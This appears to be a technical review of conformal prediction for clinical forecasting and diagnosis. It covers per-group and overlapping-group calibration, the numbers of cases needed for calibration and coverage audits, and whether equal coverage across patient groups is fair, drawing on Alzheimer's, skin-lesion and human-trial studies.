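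Per-group calibration helped the carriers and the oldest participants but lowered coverage for six of the nine groups. Coverage for Non-White participants fell from well above the target to well below it. These drops occurred because there was too little calibration data. Each calibration set had about 73 people, and Zhong and colleagues divided these people's visits by group and follow-up time, which left an average of about 17 visits per threshold and fewer for the small groups. In OASIS-3, which had 236 test visits from Non-White participants compared with 81 in ADNI, per-group calibration raised their coverage from 90.7% to 93.6%.

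These failures also depend on how Zhong and colleagues handled groups with too few calibration cases. Under the standard rule, such a group gets an infinitely wide interval. They consider such an interval useless at the bedside and use the largest calibration score as the threshold instead. With four calibration cases, for example, this capped threshold covers a new case with a probability of only 4/5. The low figures in the table therefore do not contradict the guarantee for per-group calibration, which applies to the standard rule.

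Raising the target to 95% does not solve the problem, because a threshold that already equals the largest score can't go any higher. Coverage for participants with two copies of APOE4 was 57.8% at the higher target, about the same as before.

### Adding calibration data and a minimum threshold

The modified procedure keeps the separate thresholds and makes two changes to protect small groups.

1. Divide the participants into ten parts and train ten models, so that every participant can get a score from a model that did not train on their data.
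2. For the part under test, calibrate on the scores from the other nine parts. This raises the average number of visits per threshold from about 17 to about 78.
3. Compute a threshold for each group, then use either that threshold or the pooled one, whichever is larger.

Most of the improvement in coverage came from the extra calibration data. For participants with a dementia rating above 4, coverage at a 95% target was 87.5% with pooled calibration and 72.5% with per-group calibration. It rose to 95.0% when the group's threshold was computed from the larger calibration set. In Zhong and colleagues' detailed tests on this group and on carriers, the minimum threshold added at most 0.4 points.

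Across both cohorts and models, the modified procedure raised the coverage of high-risk groups by an average of 4.3 points over pooled calibration, and by 6.7 points for the clinical groups. It covered 91% of the high-risk groups adequately, and its intervals had a median width 1.2 times that of pooled intervals calibrated on the larger data set. Intervals widened much more for some patients, such as ADNI participants with a dementia rating above 4, whose intervals were 2.1 times as wide at a 90% target. The extra width made forecasts for these patients reliable but much less precise.

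Zhong and colleagues say the procedure requires no retraining, but a hospital with only one trained model would still need to train the others to get the additional scores. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured results, because it only ensures overall coverage of at least 1 − 2α minus a small correction, which is slightly under 80% at α = 0.10.

Patients with combinations of risk factors remain difficult to cover. Among APOE4 carriers with a dementia rating above 4, coverage at a 90% target was 64% with a pooled threshold and 73% with a threshold for carriers. A threshold for this combination raised coverage to 86%, with intervals 2.2 times as wide. The minimum threshold made no further difference. These percentages come from only 22 test visits, and the typical calibration set for the combination had about 12. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the threshold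 can make up for so little data.

### Groups that overlap

An 84-year-old APOE4 carrier belongs to both an age group and a genotype group, and per-group calibration would give her two different thresholds. Calibrating a separate threshold for every combination of attributes soon leaves too little data for each, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. Using the largest threshold that applies to a patient, as Barber and colleagues do, can make the intervals unnecessarily wide.

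Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees*, fit all the groups' thresholds together. Their method starts from the fact that an ordinary threshold is the solution to a small optimization problem. Choose the threshold t that minimizes the total penalty over all calibration scores s, where the penalty is

- (1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t;
- α(t − s) if s is below t.

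At α = 0.10, a score above the threshold costs nine times as much per unit of distance as a score below it. The minimum is at the point where about 10% of the scores lie above t, because moving t in either direction from there would raise the total. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès replace the single number t with a sum such as

t(x) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if aged 80 or over) + b₂ × (1 if an APOE4 carrier).

Changing b₁ moves the threshold only for people aged 80 or over, so about 10% of that group's scores must lie above their thresholds when the loss is at its minimum. The same reasoning applies to b₂ and the carriers, however much the two groups overlap.

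The method adds the new patient to the calibration cases with each possible answer in turn and refits the sum each time. An answer enters the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. When the answer is the true one, the new patient is exchangeable with the other cases, so her score is no more likely to be above the threshold than that of anyone else in her groups.

This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every listed group, for any sample size and any distribution. If the scores vary continuously, the method also limits over-coverage. With d groups and n calibration cases, coverage in a group with population share π is at most

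1 − α + d / ((n + 1)π).

If there are ten groups and one has 5% of patients, 10,000 calibration cases keep that group's coverage within about 2 percentage points of the target. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 20 points, so coverage could fall to about 70% when the target is 90%. The guarantee applies to a combination of groups, such as carriers aged 80 or over, only if the developer lists that combination too. Otherwise, those patients could still be under-covered.

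Zhong and colleagues compared their own procedure with the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès on the same Alzheimer's forecasts. Coverage differed by about 1 percentage point on average. At a 90% target, the two gave similar widths with the normalizing flow. With the latent ODE, the Gibbs method's intervals for clinical groups were 2.35 times the pooled width, compared with 1.48 times for Zhong's procedure, whose narrower intervals had slightly lower coverage (89.8% against 91.5%). At a 95% target, the Gibbs method gave clinical groups wider intervals with both models. With the normalizing flow, they were 1.68 times the pooled width, compared with 1.42 times for Zhong's procedure. The test used the groups of one attribute at a time, so none of them overlapped, and the results don't show how well the Gibbs method handles overlapping groups, for which it is most useful.

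### Searching for groups that nobody has named

A developer can list only the groups that someone has thought of. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which listing the obvious groups fails. They simulated psychiatric patients with six possible diagnoses and gave each patient a sex and an arbitrary colour, red or blue. Three diagnoses were equally likely for red women and blue men, while the available data determined everyone else's diagnosis exactly.

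Half of the women, half of the men, half of the red patients and half of the blue patients are hard to diagnose. Calibrating by sex alone or by colour alone would therefore not improve coverage of the hard cases. Xu and colleagues tested the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès on 2,000 simulated cases at a 90% target. Coverage was 89.9% overall but 81.9% in the hidden group.

A search of the test data can reveal such a group. The usual search combines a patient's features into a single number, using a random weight for each feature. It then finds the range of this number that has the lowest coverage and contains at least a chosen share of patients. The worst-region coverage is the lowest coverage found after many random choices of weights. Xu and colleagues extended the search to include squares and products of features, so it can detect groups in which the effect of one feature depends on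 another, as with sex and colour.

Another simulation with a 90% target used 1,000 random combinations. Among regions with at least 10% of the cases, the lowest coverage was 61.6% with the usual search and 58.2% with the extended one. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a search through so many regions will also find some where coverage is low by chance. A developer can avoid this by searching for the region in one half of the test data and measuring its coverage in the other half.

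### Learning the groups

Xu and colleagues also propose a method, FAREG, that finds a poorly covered group and corrects for it.

1. One neural network compresses each patient's features into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network uses these numbers to give each patient a probability of belonging to the group. Training adjusts the probabilities to make the group's coverage as low as possible, subject to a minimum group size.
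3. The method uses these probabilities to draw a number of random groups from the calibration cases, 20 in the psychiatric simulation, and computes a threshold from each.
4. The final prediction set contains every label that passes the ordinary threshold or any of the groups' thresholds.

A third network is trained to reconstruct the original features from the compressed ones, which helps developers see what the group's members have in common. In the psychiatric simulation, it largely recovered the pattern of red women and blue men.

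The final set always includes the ordinary prediction set, so the marginal guarantee still holds. Xu and colleagues also state a guarantee of 1 − α coverage for the groups the method selects, but their proof assumes the search finds the right group, which nothing ensures in practice. As written, their formula applies step 4 to all patients, so correcting for one group can lengthen every patient's list.

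FAREG raised coverage of the hidden psychiatric group to 90.4%, but its sets averaged 2.76 diagnoses, compared with 2.53 for the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. Xu and colleagues did not test FAREG on real patients. They also tested it on nursery school applications and incomes, after deliberately adding errors to the labels of one group. On the income data, coverage of that group was 89.8%, but the average set contained 3.31 of the four income brackets.

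### Giving each patient a mixture of score distributions

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* describes a method that estimates how scores are distributed among patients like the new one, without assigning patients to groups. To work with limited data, it learns a few typical score distributions (between three and six in the main experiments) and represents each patient as a mixture of them. A neural network computes the proportions from the classifier's internal representation of the patient, so the method doesn't require data on sex or race.

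It then converts each score to a percentile of the patient's own estimated score distribution and calibrates a single threshold on the percentiles pooled across patients. Suppose the threshold is the 90th percentile and a label has a score of 0.80. That score might be at the 97th percentile for a patient whose condition the model usually classifies correctly, so the prediction set excludes the label. It might be at only the 70th percentile for a patient whose condition the model often misclassifies, so the set includes the label.

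If the estimated distributions were exactly right, every group of patients would have the target coverage, whether or not anyone had named it. Without that assumption, the method guarantees only marginal coverage and, for any group g,

coverage in g ≥ 1 − α − Δ,

where Δ is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the percentiles in that group and in the whole population. Better estimates make Δ smaller, but the clinic doesn't know its value in advance.

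The study also tested FAREG, which gives results for both methods on medical data. The gap in the table is the average distance between a group's coverage and the 90% target, counting both over-coverage and under-coverage.

| Data and groups | Gap: pooled | Gap: FAREG | Gap: stochastic grouping | Set size: pooled | Set size: FAREG | Set size: stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV), by race, sex and insurance | 27.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
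| Breast tissue (BACH), by diagnosis | 15.7 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 2.89 | 2.96 | 2.22 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K), by combinations of patient attributes | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.35 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), by combinations of patient attributes | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.39 |

The largest improvement, on hospital records, is hard to believe because the pooled result looks wrong. Overall coverage was 90.8%, and no group can exceed a 90% target by more than 10 points, so two groups of similar size, such as men and women, can't have an average gap near 27 points. The pooled method's coverage also varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, although calibration on a large set of hospital records should give almost the same coverage each time. Coverage varied nearly as much on the breast tissue data, which contain only 400 images.

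The skin and X-ray results are more plausible, and the benefits are smaller. Stochastic grouping reduced the gap by 1.3 points for skin lesions with almost no change in set size. It made no real difference for chest X-rays, where pooled calibration was already close to the target in most groups. FAREG increased the gap on both data sets. On the X-rays, its overall coverage was 93.8%, which exceeded the target by the same 3.8 points as its gap, so the drawback for patients was longer lists of diagnoses rather than more omissions.

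## How many patients it takes to calibrate and to check coverage

Separate thresholds protect a disease or a patient group only if the clinic has enough cases to compute them. The coverage guarantee holds at any sample size, but it averages over all the calibration sets the clinic might have collected. Kladny and colleagues argue that this average suits a clinic that keeps recalibrating on fresh cases, whereas a real clinic would calibrate once, or rarely, and use the same threshold for every later patient. Those patients get the coverage of that one threshold, which is called calibration-conditional coverage.

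### How far one calibration can miss the target

Suppose that the calibration cases are independent draws from one population and that their scores vary continuously. Replace each calibration score with the share of future patients who would score at or below it. This gives n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the disease. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a beta distribution:

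coverage after one calibration ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), the marginal coverage from the earlier counting argument. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the standard deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). That is 3 percentage points for the skin clinic with 99 lesions, and halving it would take about four times as many cases. The marginal guarantee controls only the mean, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. The lower tail shows how often a calibration set gives coverage well below the mean.

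Coverage falls below a level t when at least k of the n random numbers lie below t, and the chance of that is a binomial probability. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, k = 10. Coverage is then below 85% only if all ten numbers are below 0.85, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

Kladny and colleagues tested this on images of nine colon tissue types. They trained a model on 10,000 images, split part of the remaining data into many small calibration sets, and measured the coverage each set produced. With ten images per set, 19% of the sets produced coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With 200 images per set, almost none fell below 85%.

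The table shows what the formula gives at a 90% target.

| Calibration cases | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 43% | 11% |
| 100 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 48% | under 0.01% |

A larger calibration set reduces how far coverage misses the target, but not how often. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes. At that size, coverage lies between 88% and 92% in about 96% of calibrations, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

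Kladny and colleagues conclude that guarantees for a single calibration are informative only when the calibration set is very large. This seems too pessimistic, since with 200 calibration cases the same formula gives 98.5% confidence that coverage is at least 85%. But a hospital may take years to see 200 cases of one rare disease.

### Choosing the size in advance

Vovk turned this into a guarantee with two error rates. One is the miscoverage level α, and the other, δ, is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ,

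coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A developer can choose n by deciding how large a shortfall in coverage is tolerable and solving for n. Suppose a clinic calibrates at α = 0.10 and wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 85%. Then √(ln(20)/(2n)) must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600 cases.

This simple bound requires more cases than necessary because it uses an inequality that ignores how small α is. Vovk also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution, which lowers the requirement to about 110 cases. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) derives a formula that accounts for α and falls between the two. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the simple bound allows a coverage shortfall of 3.9 percentage points, Duchi's allows 2.8, and the exact calculation gives 1.6.

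A clinic that wants to be confident of at least 90% coverage has to aim higher than 90%. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the beta distribution to find the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of falling short to at most δ. With 100 calibration cases and δ = 0.10, the clinic uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 91st. The chance that coverage is below 90% drops from 45% to 6%, and average coverage rises to 94%, but the prediction sets get larger. On data from twelve chemical toxicity tests, the average set grew from 1.41 to 1.54 of the two possible labels, and to 1.78 with a cruder correction similar to Vovk's simple bound.

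With too few calibration cases, even using the largest calibration score as the threshold can't guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence. With n cases, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops under 5% at 29 cases. For a 95% coverage target, the minimum is 59. Engineers face the same problem when they need error limits for a sparsely sampled part of an aircraft. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar solution.

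### When a disease has only a handful of cases

With per-class calibration, n in these formulas is the number of calibration cases with that disease, however many patients the clinic has in total. The threshold is finite only if k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is no larger than n, which requires

n ≥ ⌈1/α⌉ − 1.

The minimum is therefore 9 cases at a 90% target, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The skin clinic's nine melanomas are just enough for a 90% target, but with its one calibration set, there is a 23% chance that melanoma coverage is below 85% and a 13% chance that it is below 80%. Vovk recommends at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

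A sample expected to include nine cases on average can include fewer by chance, so reliably collecting nine takes more patients. In the lung cancer cohort, where 22.8% of patients died, 40 patients would include about nine deaths on average. Li and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of at least nine deaths requires 55 patients.

Only 115 of the 10,015 images in HAM10K show its rarest class, dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. If the 500 images on which Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated had the same mix as the whole collection, they would include

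500 × 115/10,015 ≈ 5.7

dermatofibromas on average. The chance of getting at least nine is only about 12%. To have a 90% chance, the clinic would need roughly 1,100 calibration images, and to have 1,000 dermatofibromas it would need about 87,000.

A developer with six dermatofibroma cases for calibration can follow the standard convention and set the threshold for that label to infinity. This preserves the coverage guarantee but puts "dermatofibroma" in every patient's prediction set. The result is worse with per-group calibration, because every patient in a group with an infinite threshold gets a set containing every possible label, or an interval of infinite width.

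The alternative is the capped threshold from the Alzheimer's audit, but its coverage averages only n/(n + 1) with n calibration cases, which is 86% with six cases and 50% with one. Zhong and colleagues compared this formula with the measured coverage of 1,346 small groups in one of their Alzheimer's tests. The average difference was 0.2 percentage points, although coverage in groups with a single calibration case was about 60% instead of the predicted 50%.

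The infinite threshold is safer for a dangerous disease because the label is always listed, so nobody will exclude the disease because its label is missing. But if several diseases have infinite thresholds, every list becomes long. Whichever convention a developer uses, doctors need to know which labels it affects, because a capped threshold looks the same as one that meets the target.

### Making scarce cases go further

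Cross-conformal prediction, the ten-model scheme used in the Alzheimer's study, uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. All 115 dermatofibromas could then help set the threshold, instead of five or six.

The guarantee is weaker, at slightly under 1 − 2α, because the scores come from different models and the new patient's score is no longer exchangeable with all of them. Full conformal prediction also uses all the data for both purposes, but Duchi notes that it can't offer a guarantee that holds for one particular data set.

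Merging rare classes reduces the number of calibration patients needed. HAM10K has 142 images of vascular lesions, so a threshold shared between these and the dermatofibromas would rest on about 13 cases in a calibration set of 500. The two labels can stay separate in the prediction sets. But the 90% guarantee then applies to the two conditions combined, and the bound 1 − α/π applies within the merged class. Dermatofibromas make up 45% of that class, so their guaranteed coverage is only 78%. Clustering limits this loss by merging classes with similar scores, but identifying those classes also takes data.

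A developer can also merge the labels. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions as benign or malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. Most of the prediction sets then contained both labels.

A third option is the minimum threshold from the Alzheimer's study, which keeps each group's threshold at or above the pooled one. No group's coverage can fall below what pooled calibration gives it, so the marginal guarantee still holds. However, groups that are easy to predict get larger sets than they need, and a group is still under-covered if the threshold it needs is above both its own estimate and the pooled threshold. For APOE4 carriers with low cognitive scores, the minimum raised coverage from 89% to 93% against a 95% target, or one more covered visit out of 28.

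### Whether to train or calibrate with new cases

Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that extra labelled cases might do more good in training. Vovk partly agrees, since the calibration set contributes nothing to the model. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, reports that developers commonly set aside 25% to 33% of their data for calibration, though the recommended share is half for some methods. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) warns that this can leave a survival model too poorly trained to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and calibration can't restore that ability.

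In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) derive the split between training and calibration data that gives the shortest intervals when the model predicts a number. The best proportion depends on the type of model and how quickly its errors shrink with more training data. They analyse the population as a whole and don't address how to divide the few cases of a rare disease.

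The objection is strong for common diseases. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 calibration cases reduces the standard deviation of coverage from 0.95 to 0.67 percentage points, too small a change to matter to patients, while training on the extra 1,000 cases might make the model more accurate and the sets smaller. For a rare disease, the first few dozen calibration cases matter much more. A quarter of HAM10K's 115 dermatofibroma images is 29, which leaves 86 for training. Those 29 are just enough for 95% confidence in at least 90% coverage if the clinic uses the largest score as the threshold. Training on all 115 might give a better model, but nobody would know how often its sets included "dermatofibroma" for patients who have one.

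### How many cases it takes to check coverage

The calibration cases can't be used to check coverage. By construction, k of the n calibration scores lie at or below the threshold, so the skin clinic will always find that its sets cover 90 of its 99 calibration lesions. It needs a separate test set, which Zwart calls an audit set, and for a rare disease this leaves fewer cases for calibration. The lung cancer cohort had 123 patients and 28 deaths. Li and colleagues assigned 55 patients to calibration and 31 to another correction, which left 37 for testing, of whom only about eight would have died.

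Angelopoulos and Bates describe a check that needs no extra cases. The developer repeatedly shuffles the labelled data, splits it into calibration and test cases, and averages the coverage over many splits. An average far from the target suggests a programming error. The check provides little information about the threshold a clinic has installed, because the developer computes a new threshold for each split. Repeating the shuffle also adds no evidence about patients outside the data.

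For a fixed threshold and independent test cases, the number of cases covered follows a binomial distribution, and an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of true coverages compatible with that number. In the Alzheimer's audit, pooled intervals with a 90% target covered 39 of 45 visits (86.7%) by participants with two copies of APOE4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 95%. If true coverage were 90%, a result this low or lower would occur 29% of the time. But the confidence interval also includes 75%, so the data show neither that the group is under-covered nor that it is adequately covered.

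Even if a group's true coverage were 90%, its measured coverage over 45 independent visits would fall more than one point short 47% of the time, and the audit would then count the group as under-covered.

To detect a real drop from 90% to 85%, a clinic needs far more cases. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the drop, the usual approximation gives

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250.

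An exact calculation gives slightly more. All 250 patients must have the disease, or belong to the group, that the clinic is checking. For dermatofibroma, that would take a test set of about 22,000 images with the same mix of diseases as HAM10K. A larger drop in coverage, from 90% to 80%, takes only about 70 cases to detect.

### Repeated visits by the same patient

The binomial calculation treats the 45 visits as independent, but Zhong and colleagues combined visits at 12, 24 and 48 months, so one participant could contribute three. A model that predicts a person's decline poorly at 12 months will often do so at 24 months too. In the extreme case, each participant contributes three visits that are either all covered or all missed, and the 45 visits provide only as much information as 15 people. If 13 of those 15 people were covered, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would be 60% to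 98%.

The remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples people instead of visits. The analyst draws participants at random with replacement, keeps all their visits, recomputes coverage, and repeats this many times to see how much coverage varies. Zhong and colleagues did this for some of their results. With per-group calibration and a 95% target, measured coverage for participants with two copies of APOE4 was 58%, with an interval from 51% to 78%. Chance can't explain a shortfall this large, even in a small group.

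Calibrating on 100 visits by 33 people also gives a less stable threshold than calibrating on 100 visits by 100 different people, so the beta formula understates the risk of a bad calibration. The same applies to HAM10K, which includes several photographs of some lesions. A developer can choose one visit per person at random, which restores independence but discards data. At a minimum, all of a person's visits should be on the same side of every split, as they were in the Alzheimer's study. Otherwise the model may be tested on people who were also in its training data.

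### Checking many groups at once

An audit of many groups will find some that look under-covered even if none are. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about three of the 68 combinations in the Alzheimer's audit would fail by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%.

The same problem affects the lowest coverage found in any group, a measure that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. Suppose a clinic tests ten groups of 45 patients, all with a true coverage of 90%. There is a 54% chance that at least one group will have a measured coverage of 82% or lower. The clinic therefore needs to compare the lowest figure with what chance would produce for groups of that size.

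It helps to choose the groups before seeing the results, as Zhong and colleagues did. Similarly, Zwart points out that the exact interval is valid for a quantity and a threshold fixed in advance, but not for the best of several that a developer has tried on the audit data. A clinic can also divide the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 68 tests, each has a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, and detecting a five-point shortfall takes about 630 cases per group instead of 250.

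Few hospitals have that many patients in every group that matters. Averaging coverage over related groups requires fewer patients in each, so Zhong and colleagues could establish a shortfall for clinical high-risk groups as a whole, but the average can't show which of those groups fall short.

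## Whether equal coverage is fair to patient groups

A hospital with enough cases to give every patient group the same coverage must still decide whether it should. Romano and colleagues argue that it should, but later experiments suggest that equal coverage can widen the gap between groups in how much prediction sets improve the accuracy of people's decisions.

### The argument for equal coverage

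The argument of Romano and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use a model's predictions need an understandable measure of how uncertain they are. An interval that contains the true outcome 90% of the time provides one.
2. The stated 90% should be true for every protected group, such as each sex or race. Otherwise the same figure means different things for different patients.
3. If the model predicts one group less well, equal coverage gives that group wider intervals. This makes the problem visible and may prompt someone to collect more data or measure better features.
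4. Statisticians should supply accurate information and leave the choice of action to policymakers.

Romano and colleagues treat equal coverage as a requirement and equal interval length as desirable. They compare this to hypothesis testing, where researchers must limit false positives and then try to get as much power as possible. In a 2019 preprint, they suggested that intervals with equal coverage and equal length might be a sign of truly fair treatment. In the 2020 version, they dropped this suggestion and warned against assuming that a fair procedure must give equal lengths. If outcomes vary more in one group, equalizing lengths may require making another group's intervals less precise than they could be.

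The second step supports a minimum level of coverage more clearly than exact equality. If the hospital promised 90% coverage, a group that gets 95% has little reason to complain, except that its intervals are wider than necessary.

The example uses data on 15,656 people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. A neural network predicted how much care each person used, measured by visits to doctors and hospitals rather than by spending. The table shows results at a 90% coverage target, averaged over 40 random splits of the data. Interval lengths are on a logarithmic scale.

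| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, fixed width | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Per-group, fixed width | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Pooled, adaptive width | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Per-group, adaptive width | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Pooled calibration with fixed-width intervals under-covered white participants. Calibrating each group separately corrected this by making white participants' intervals 15% longer than those of non-white participants. The adaptive score, which uses estimated upper and lower quantiles of the outcome, almost equalized coverage without separate thresholds, but the difference in interval length between the groups was even larger.

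### Why equal coverage and equal set size conflict

The main objection to equal coverage is that longer prediction sets are less useful. For a poorly predicted group, equal coverage may produce sets that miss the correct diagnosis less often but list more possible diagnoses.

Suppose a classifier ranks the possible diagnoses for patients in two groups, one easy to diagnose and one hard. In the easy group, it ranks the true diagnosis first for 90% of patients and second for another 8%. In the hard group, the figures are 70% and 20%. The clinic decides how many of the top-ranked diagnoses to list for each group. A doctor always accepts a single listed diagnosis. When two are listed and one is true, the doctor picks the true one 80% of the time.

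| Rule | Labels listed (easy, hard) | Coverage (easy, hard) | Correct final diagnoses (easy, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for everyone | 1, 1 | 90%, 70% | 90%, 70% |
| Equal coverage | 1, 2 | 90%, 90% | 90%, 72% |
| Two labels for everyone | 2, 2 | 98%, 90% | 78%, 72% |

The clinic can't equalize both coverage and set size here unless it lists every diagnosis for everyone or gives the easy group worse sets than the model could produce. The accuracy of final diagnoses is most equal between the groups when everyone gets two labels, but only because the doctor makes more mistakes in the easy group. The hard group does no better than it would under equal coverage.

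The second label helps the hard group only if the doctor picks the correct label more than 78% of the time (70/90) when it is one of the two. Always taking the model's first choice would match that rate, so the second label does harm if the doctor chooses between the two less accurately than the model. This is more likely if the list doesn't show which label the model ranked first.

### Experiments with people

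Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested the objection in randomized trials with 600 online participants. There were three tasks:

- naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options;
- naming a person's occupation from a short biography, with 10 options;
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with 8 options.

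Cresswell and colleagues grouped the photographs by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by the gender of the person described or recorded. Each task had 200 participants, divided equally among four conditions: no help, sets from pooled calibration, sets from per-group calibration, and sets from a non-conformal method that minimizes errors for a given average set size. All the sets aimed at 90% coverage. Each participant answered 50 questions.

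For each group, Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much the sets changed the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. They divided the result for the most-helped group by that for the least-helped group, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally. The coverage and set-size gaps in the table are the largest differences between groups.

| Task | Calibration | Coverage gap (points) | Set-size gap (labels) | Benefit ratio |
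|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Per-group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Per-group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Per-group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Per-group calibration made coverage more equal in every task, but it made the benefits less equal. With the voice recordings, pooled sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 36% for male speakers and 34% for female speakers, while per-group sets raised them by 12% for male speakers and 43% for female speakers. For photographs of older people, the odds were 8% higher than those of unaided participants with pooled sets and 9% lower with per-group sets, though neither difference was statistically significant.

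The effect has the same direction in all three tasks, but its size is uncertain. If the two kinds of calibration were equivalent, all three effects would still be in this direction by chance one time in eight.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead. Across tasks and methods, larger differences in set size were associated with less equal benefits, while differences in coverage showed no such pattern. This is only a correlation, and it did not hold for the non-conformal method, where average set sizes for men's and women's biographies differed by only 0.01 labels but the benefit ratio was 1.34, about the same as with per-group calibration.

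### Experiments with language models

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models so they could compare more methods. They used the same three tasks and added a fourth, predicting which of ten income brackets a person belongs to, with groups defined by race. The main measure was again the benefit ratio, now given as the percentage by which it exceeds 1, so 0% means equal benefit.

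Two of the methods do not use a separate threshold for each group. Ding and colleagues' label clustering gives similar classes a shared threshold. Backward conformal prediction first limits the size of the prediction set and lets the coverage level vary.

| Task | Pooled | Per-group | Label clustering | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.0% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Biographies | 6.9% | 8.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
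| Recordings | 10.5% | 79.2% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| Income | 19.4% | 17.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |

Liu and colleagues favour label clustering as a compromise between fairness and usefulness. It outperformed per-group calibration in all four tasks, but pooled calibration in only two. Backward prediction had the most equal benefits in two tasks, but its sets were larger than those from label clustering and improved accuracy less.

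The income task shows why equality alone is a poor measure of success. Per-group calibration gave the smallest gap in final accuracy between racial groups, 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for pooled calibration. But its prediction sets contained an average of 7.2 of the ten income brackets, and it raised overall accuracy only from the language model's unaided 14.7% to 14.9%, while pooled calibration raised it to 20.4%.

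These results are weaker evidence than the trials with people. Liu and colleagues adjusted for how often the language model chose an answer from the set. Without this adjustment, the result for biographies reversed, with a gap of 27.4% for pooled calibration and 9.9% for per-group calibration. They justify the adjustment partly on the grounds that it makes the results agree with the human trials, so that agreement isn't independent confirmation.

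The measure is also sensitive to noise because it compares the most-helped group with the least-helped one. When Liu and colleagues resampled the answers for the photographs, the gap for pooled calibration averaged 23.4% instead of 9.0%.

### When a longer set is worth its cost

In both studies, whoever saw the set had to choose one answer, and every mistake counted the same. A dermatologist who sees "mole or melanoma" can take a biopsy instead of choosing, and a biopsy usually does much less harm than a missed cancer.

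Suppose a clinic takes a biopsy whenever a patient's prediction set includes "melanoma". One group that is hard to diagnose has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have melanoma, and the clinic is considering raising the threshold for this group.

| | Pooled threshold | Higher threshold for this group |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas biopsied | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Moles biopsied | 100 of 950 | 300 of 950 |

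With the higher threshold, the clinic finds ten more melanomas and does 200 more biopsies of harmless moles, or 20 for each extra melanoma. If missing a melanoma is worse than 20 unnecessary biopsies, the larger sets are better for this group. A rule requiring equal set sizes could prevent the clinic from using the higher threshold.

Equal coverage by group does not guarantee this benefit either, because a group can reach its coverage target while its prediction sets miss most melanomas. The clinic needs to set a minimum coverage for melanoma within each group.

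The objection to longer sets is stronger when the list is long or the next test is risky. A biopsy can decide between two skin conditions, but a list of 30 gives a doctor much less guidance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a retinal disease screening benchmark, cautions that coverage near the target doesn't establish clinical usefulness.

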